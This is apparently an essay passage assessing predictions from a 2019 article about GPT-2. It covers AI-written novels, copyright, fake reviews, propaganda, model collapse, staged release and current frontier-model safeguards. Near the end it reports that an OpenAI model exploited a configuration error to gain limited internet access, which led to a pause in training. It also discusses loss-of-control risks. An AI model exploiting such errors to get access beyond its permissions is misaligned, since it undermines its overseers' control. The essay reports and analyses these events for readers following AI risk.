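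The self-publishing romance novelist Coral Hart says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software. That is more than 16 novels a month. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), which summarises an article in The Guardian, reports that Hart explains her pace by saying Amazon's algorithm favours authors who release a new book at least once a month. She also says she knows of authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters. If so, ghostwriters may lose work to AI before the authors named on the covers do.

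Dan Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, describes a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than those by human authors. The lower sales don't prove that readers rejected the prose, because people who produce many books quickly may also spend less on covers and advertising. AI books could still hurt human authors, since a book that costs almost nothing to write can make money on very few sales, and thousands of them can make other books harder to find. Holloway says the study suggested that AI was putting commercial pressure on independent authors.

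Some readers may stop buying certain kinds of book. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that people were using language models to generate "a *lot* of fiction" for themselves. Readers who generate stories to their own taste take business from authors even if no machine-written book reaches the market, whereas Seabrook had imagined one superauthor captivating everyone.

Traditional publishers have so far treated hidden AI use as a reason to cancel a book. Entangled Text reports that the German publisher Rowohlt dropped a translation of a novel by Thélyson Orélien, citing undisclosed use of generative AI. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) notes that authors have lost deals after accusations of using AI. Such decisions protect the value of a human byline, but they put honest writers at risk of false accusation. Hart advises authors who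 use AI not to disclose it. The Villanova results suggest a commercial reason, since readers rate a story higher when they think a person wrote it.

These figures on costs, output and sales show that the threat to writers is real, but none of them measures how many writers have lost work or income.

### Consent and payment

The fine-tuning experiment also matters for copyright. American law protects an author's particular words but not a style, so a new passage that sounds like Atwood doesn't in itself infringe. But to make it, the researchers had to copy the books into a training set. Developers defend such copying as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. When courts decide whether a use is fair, they consider harm to the market for the original work, among other factors.

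In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by 13 authors, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but accepted that a flood of competing machine-written books could count as this kind of harm. He suspected that well-known authors would suffer less because their styles are distinctive. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that the competition could be considerable if readers prefer AI imitations of authors whose market value lies in a distinctive voice. They argue that fine-tuning a model on one author's works to emulate them should not be fair use. Their results make substitution more plausible, but the readers in their experiment chose between unlabelled excerpts and paid nothing, so it can't show how many people would buy the imitations.

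In 2019, The New Yorker let OpenAI train on its archive solely for Seabrook's article. Seabrook doesn't mention anyone asking the writers whose work was in the archive. The magazine's owner, Condé Nast, later made a commercial agreement with OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI strikes search deal with Condé Nast* (2024) reported on August 20 that the multiyear licence allowed OpenAI to display material from The New Yorker, Vogue and other titles in ChatGPT and in SearchGPT, a prototype search engine. In a memo published by InPublishing, Condé Nast's chief executive, Roger Lynch, praised OpenAI for taking publishers' rights seriously and promised to keep fighting for fair deals with other AI developers.

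Unlike the 2019 arrangement, which was for training, the 2024 announcement was about displaying articles to users. The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with Condé Nast to add content to ChatGPT and SearchGPT* noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI could also train its models on the material. The companies did not disclose the terms, so it was also unclear whether any of the money would go to the articles' writers.

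## Misuse, machine text online and the case for staged release

The New Yorker could set terms for the use of its own archive, but no one could control how strangers used a text generator trained on other people's prose. Seabrook wrote that they might produce fake reviews, political disinformation, false analyst reports and extremist tracts. The first two have appeared on a large scale.

### Fake reviews

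Businesses were already paying people to write fake reviews in 2019, so this was the safest of his guesses. Generating them by machine didn't require the full GPT-2. In a 2019 experiment cited by Solaiman and colleagues, Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest version, which was already public, and got convincing fake Yelp and Amazon reviews.

In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service had a feature for generating reviews. The commission said some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews, but it counted drafts and did not establish how many were posted. It set aside its order in December 2025.

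The Transparency Company, which looks for fake reviews, gave the Associated Press a broader estimate in 2024. Of 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services, it judged about 14 percent likely to be fake and 2.3 million to be partly or wholly AI-generated. Even if all 2.3 million were fake, people wrote more than three quarters of the suspected fakes. Some of the 2.3 million may be honest, since a real customer can ask a chatbot to tidy up a complaint. Neither source measured whether machine-written reviews "skew the market much more effectively", as Seabrook expected.

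### Political disinformation

His own example was Russian trolls posting about Brexit. It soon became outdated, because Britain left the European Union in January 2020, less than three months after OpenAI released the full GPT-2. His general prediction held up better. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a website with ties to Russia that began using GPT-3 in 2023 to rewrite other outlets' articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the site's earlier ones.

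Reaching people is harder. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models. It rated none of them above 2 on a six-point scale that measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media personas. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing they posted went viral. Companies can report only the campaigns they catch, which may be the clumsier ones.

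In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested whether such text persuades the people who do read it, using a sample of 8,221 Americans. Among people who had read no article, 24 percent agreed with the propaganda's claim, compared with 47 percent of those who had read real covert propaganda and 44 percent of those who had read GPT-3's version. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, an earlier experiment with GPT-2, found that reading the model's stories did little to change people's views on policy. The results are compatible, because someone can accept a claim about sanctions or drone strikes without changing their opinion about what the government should do.

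Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, who worked on the GPT-2 experiment, argued in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times* that it is a mistake to look for changed minds. They wrote that Russia's Internet Research Agency was trying to entrench attitudes Americans already had. Another tactic is to produce so much noise that people stop following the news. A survey taken just after someone reads one article would miss both effects.

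### Market crashes and extremist tracts

No well-documented crash matches Seabrook's scenario, in which machine-written analyst reports trick trading programs into selling. The nearest case involved a fake image, apparently AI-generated, of an explosion near the Pentagon. It spread on Twitter in May 2023, and the S&P 500 fell by about 0.3 percent before recovering within minutes.

I doubt that a lack of good prose ever held back disinformation. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted one sentence about explosions at the White House, and American shares briefly lost more than $130 billion in value. The hackers needed a source that traders trusted, which a language model does not supply.

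The evidence on machine-written extremist tracts comes mostly from the laboratory. Solaiman and colleagues report that researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing and compared the vocabulary and topics of the results. The models learned each ideology fairly quickly and could produce "substantively consistent text". In 2023, the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism said it had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated material from terrorist and violent extremist sources, and described this material as early experimentation.

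Seabrook imagined new tracts from a dead preacher, Anwar al-Awlaki, but the closer parallel is in audio rather than text. In 2024 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue documented the spread of Hitler's speeches in English, in an AI imitation of his voice. These were translations of real speeches, not new compositions. Al-Awlaki also left many hours of real recordings, so his followers already had plenty of material. None of this evidence measures whether machine-made extremist material has recruited anyone.

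### How much of the web is machine-written

Seabrook also pictured a "burst water main of babble" flooding the internet and drowning out human voices. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, tested this in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) by running a detector on 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025. By late 2024, about half of new articles were mostly machine-written, and the share then levelled off.

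Graphite estimated that its detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human articles and missed 0.6 percent of machine ones. Correcting for both errors only lowers a measured share of 50 percent to about 48 percent. The errors would matter far more if machine text were rare. If one article in twenty were machine-written and a detector classified 95 percent of each kind correctly, half the articles it flagged would be human. Graphite's correction assumes that the detector catches other models' articles as reliably as the GPT-4o articles used to measure its misses.

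Newspapers contain much less. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Jenna Russell and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 newspapers published in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged about 9 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated. Wrongly flagging one human article in a hundred would account for less than one of those nine percentage points. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles, and only five disclosed the use of AI.

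Machine-written articles did flood the web, but they have not crowded out human writers in Google's search results, where Graphite found that people had written 86 percent of the articles. Counts of new articles measure what people publish, and most of the machine-written ones may have very few readers.

### Training on machine text

Seabrook also predicted that models would train on this output, "like a cow chewing its cud". Researchers later named the damage this can do "model collapse".

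Suppose a model learns from 100 sentences, one of which mentions a heron, and then writes 100 sentences of its own. Each has a 1 percent chance of mentioning a heron, so the chance that none does is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. If that happens, a second model trained only on the new sentences will never mention herons, and neither will any model trained on its output. Other rare subjects disappear in the same way, and common ones take their place.

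Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next version on its output, and repeated the process. When they prompted the ninth generation with a passage about medieval architecture, it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Quality fell much less when they kept a random tenth of the original text in each round.

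Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied that exception in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They pointed out that new text on the web adds to the old text instead of replacing it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that if each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth model's error is ten times the first's. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's. In their experiments, language models also didn't collapse when the original text stayed in the training data. In the example above, every later model could still learn from the sentence about the heron.

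Seabrook was right that machine text would become abundant and that models would train on it. Developers now even generate some of their training text on purpose. But he expected this text to be "meaningless prose", and language models became much more capable while the web was filling with their output. The abundance of machine text does make it harder for developers to find fresh human writing.

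### Why OpenAI waited in 2019

OpenAI feared that GPT-2 would make disinformation cheaper. The company released it in stages, hoping to study how people used the smaller versions before publishing the larger ones, and to give the public time to become more suspicious of text. Solaiman and colleagues reported the results in November 2019.

OpenAI had monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding and made no progress that OpenAI could see. The discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted it. If so, the warning had attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about. The company admitted that it could not observe skilled criminals or states in this way, and said it knew of several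 governments that had experimented with language models.

Kreps and McCain tested how credible readers found fake news written by GPT-2. They gave three sizes of the model the opening of a real New York Times story, generated 20 continuations with each, and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the stories by the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 percent of the time. They found those by the two larger versions credible around 75 percent of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for the real Times stories.

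A follow-up study replaced selection by hand with a script that screened out obvious faults. Readers often noticed inaccuracies but explained them away because the story sounded plausible, much as Seabrook had read past the puddle of gravy. Going from 774 million parameters to the full model made less difference than the previous increase in size.

That last finding weakens the case for the final months of the delay. The version with 774 million parameters was already public by then, so anyone with the skill to run it could make fake news almost as credible as the full model's. Others had also copied the research. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a replica but decided against publishing it. A group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done.

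The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the danger was small. I think the danger from unskilled users was small, because little happened even after a nearly equivalent model was public. Mark Liberman had reached a similar conclusion from the program's blunders, but the credibility study suggests that readers forgive many of those. A better explanation is that GPT-2 was awkward to use and a person still had to check what it wrote.

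### The charge of a publicity stunt

Seabrook wrote that critics considered the delay "a grandiose publicity stunt", but he thought it was in keeping with OpenAI's mission. Attention was useful to the company, which changed its legal structure in March 2019 to attract investors. Microsoft announced a billion-dollar investment that July.

But OpenAI's behaviour after the announcement is hard to explain as marketing alone. It gave four outside research groups access to the model to study its risks and biases, released a tool for detecting the model's text, and published findings that made the warning look premature. OpenAI could have been sincerely worried and also benefited from saying so, and neither the investment nor the research shows which motive came first.

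### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI's 2019 report correctly predicted that, because it was hard to get consistently convincing text out of GPT-2, someone would eventually build an easy public service for generating text in bulk. The report called this "a substantial threat".

OpenAI opened such a service itself the following year. Renée DiResta's article *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite* (2020) describes GPT-3's beta release that June. Customers sent prompts to OpenAI's computers and received text back, but the company did not release the model's parameters. It admitted users gradually from a waiting list. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no waiting list and was free to anyone who opened an account.

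This was a different kind of caution from staged release. Once OpenAI had published GPT-2's parameters, it could not take them back or see what people did with them. When a model runs on its own computers, OpenAI can watch for abuse and close accounts, which is how it caught the five covert campaigns. DiResta explained that propagandists would still want the technology because the people they hire can expose an operation. A recent influence operation had hired unwitting American journalists to write for a fake news outlet, and some of them later gave interviews about how it worked. Using a text generator avoids that risk, although its owner may keep records.

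### What Jack Clark concluded

Jack Clark, who helped write OpenAI's 2019 report and later moved to Anthropic, reconsidered the decision five years later. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly with much better systems released much later. The effects also seemed to him less significant than the company had expected. His account is more credible because he was criticising his own judgment, but he named no cases and offered no measurements.

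Clark thought OpenAI had been wrong to ask what an evil version of itself would do with GPT-2, because few organisations had that much skill. Misuse spread when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT arrived, as the 2019 report had partly foreseen. OpenAI had also missed what Clark considered probably the most disruptive use, people producing low-grade content to make money. Seabrook came closer to predicting this with his image of a burst water main than the company did with its list of malicious uses, although he didn't mention the money either.

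Clark also suspected that the slow release had backfired because people saw OpenAI break with the custom of publishing research openly and built similar models to prove it wrong. This is plausible for the group at Brown, but nobody can know how many replicas would have appeared without the slow release.

Clark's strongest argument was about cost. Training GPT-2 cost perhaps $50,000 in 2019, and he estimated that the same job cost about $250 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 figure at around $20. Clark concluded that no one can control a technology that gets so much cheaper so quickly. That is a good argument against trying to keep a model secret permanently. But OpenAI had wanted only a nine-month delay, and the fall in cost doesn't show that such a delay is useless if people spend it preparing.

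### What developers delay now

OpenAI has since given less priority to the misuse it feared in 2019. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, it still listed persuasion among its main risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and AI autonomy (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes estimating the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The company said its work on harmful manipulation was still at an early stage, and that measures beyond testing the model itself were the best way to deal with many manipulation risks, including influence operations.

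Precautions now also start earlier. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical, for its cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

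A system like that can do damage before anyone releases it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out safeguards for research, employee use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In 2019 the company worried about what outsiders would do with GPT-2, while its own staff could use the model freely.

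Dario Amodei, who showed Seabrook the Hemingway passage, now runs Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he listed the risks as losing control of AI, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace of progress overall. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

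The speed limit would make a company wait before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will start with 14 days and is delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days absurdly short. He compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop the car.

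The old suspicion about motives has also returned. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that state laws and companies' legal liability should not be weakened, but thought Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

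In 2019 OpenAI withheld its best model from the public for nine months while continuing to use it. Anthropic's 14-day promise restricts the company's own research but does not limit when the public may use the model.
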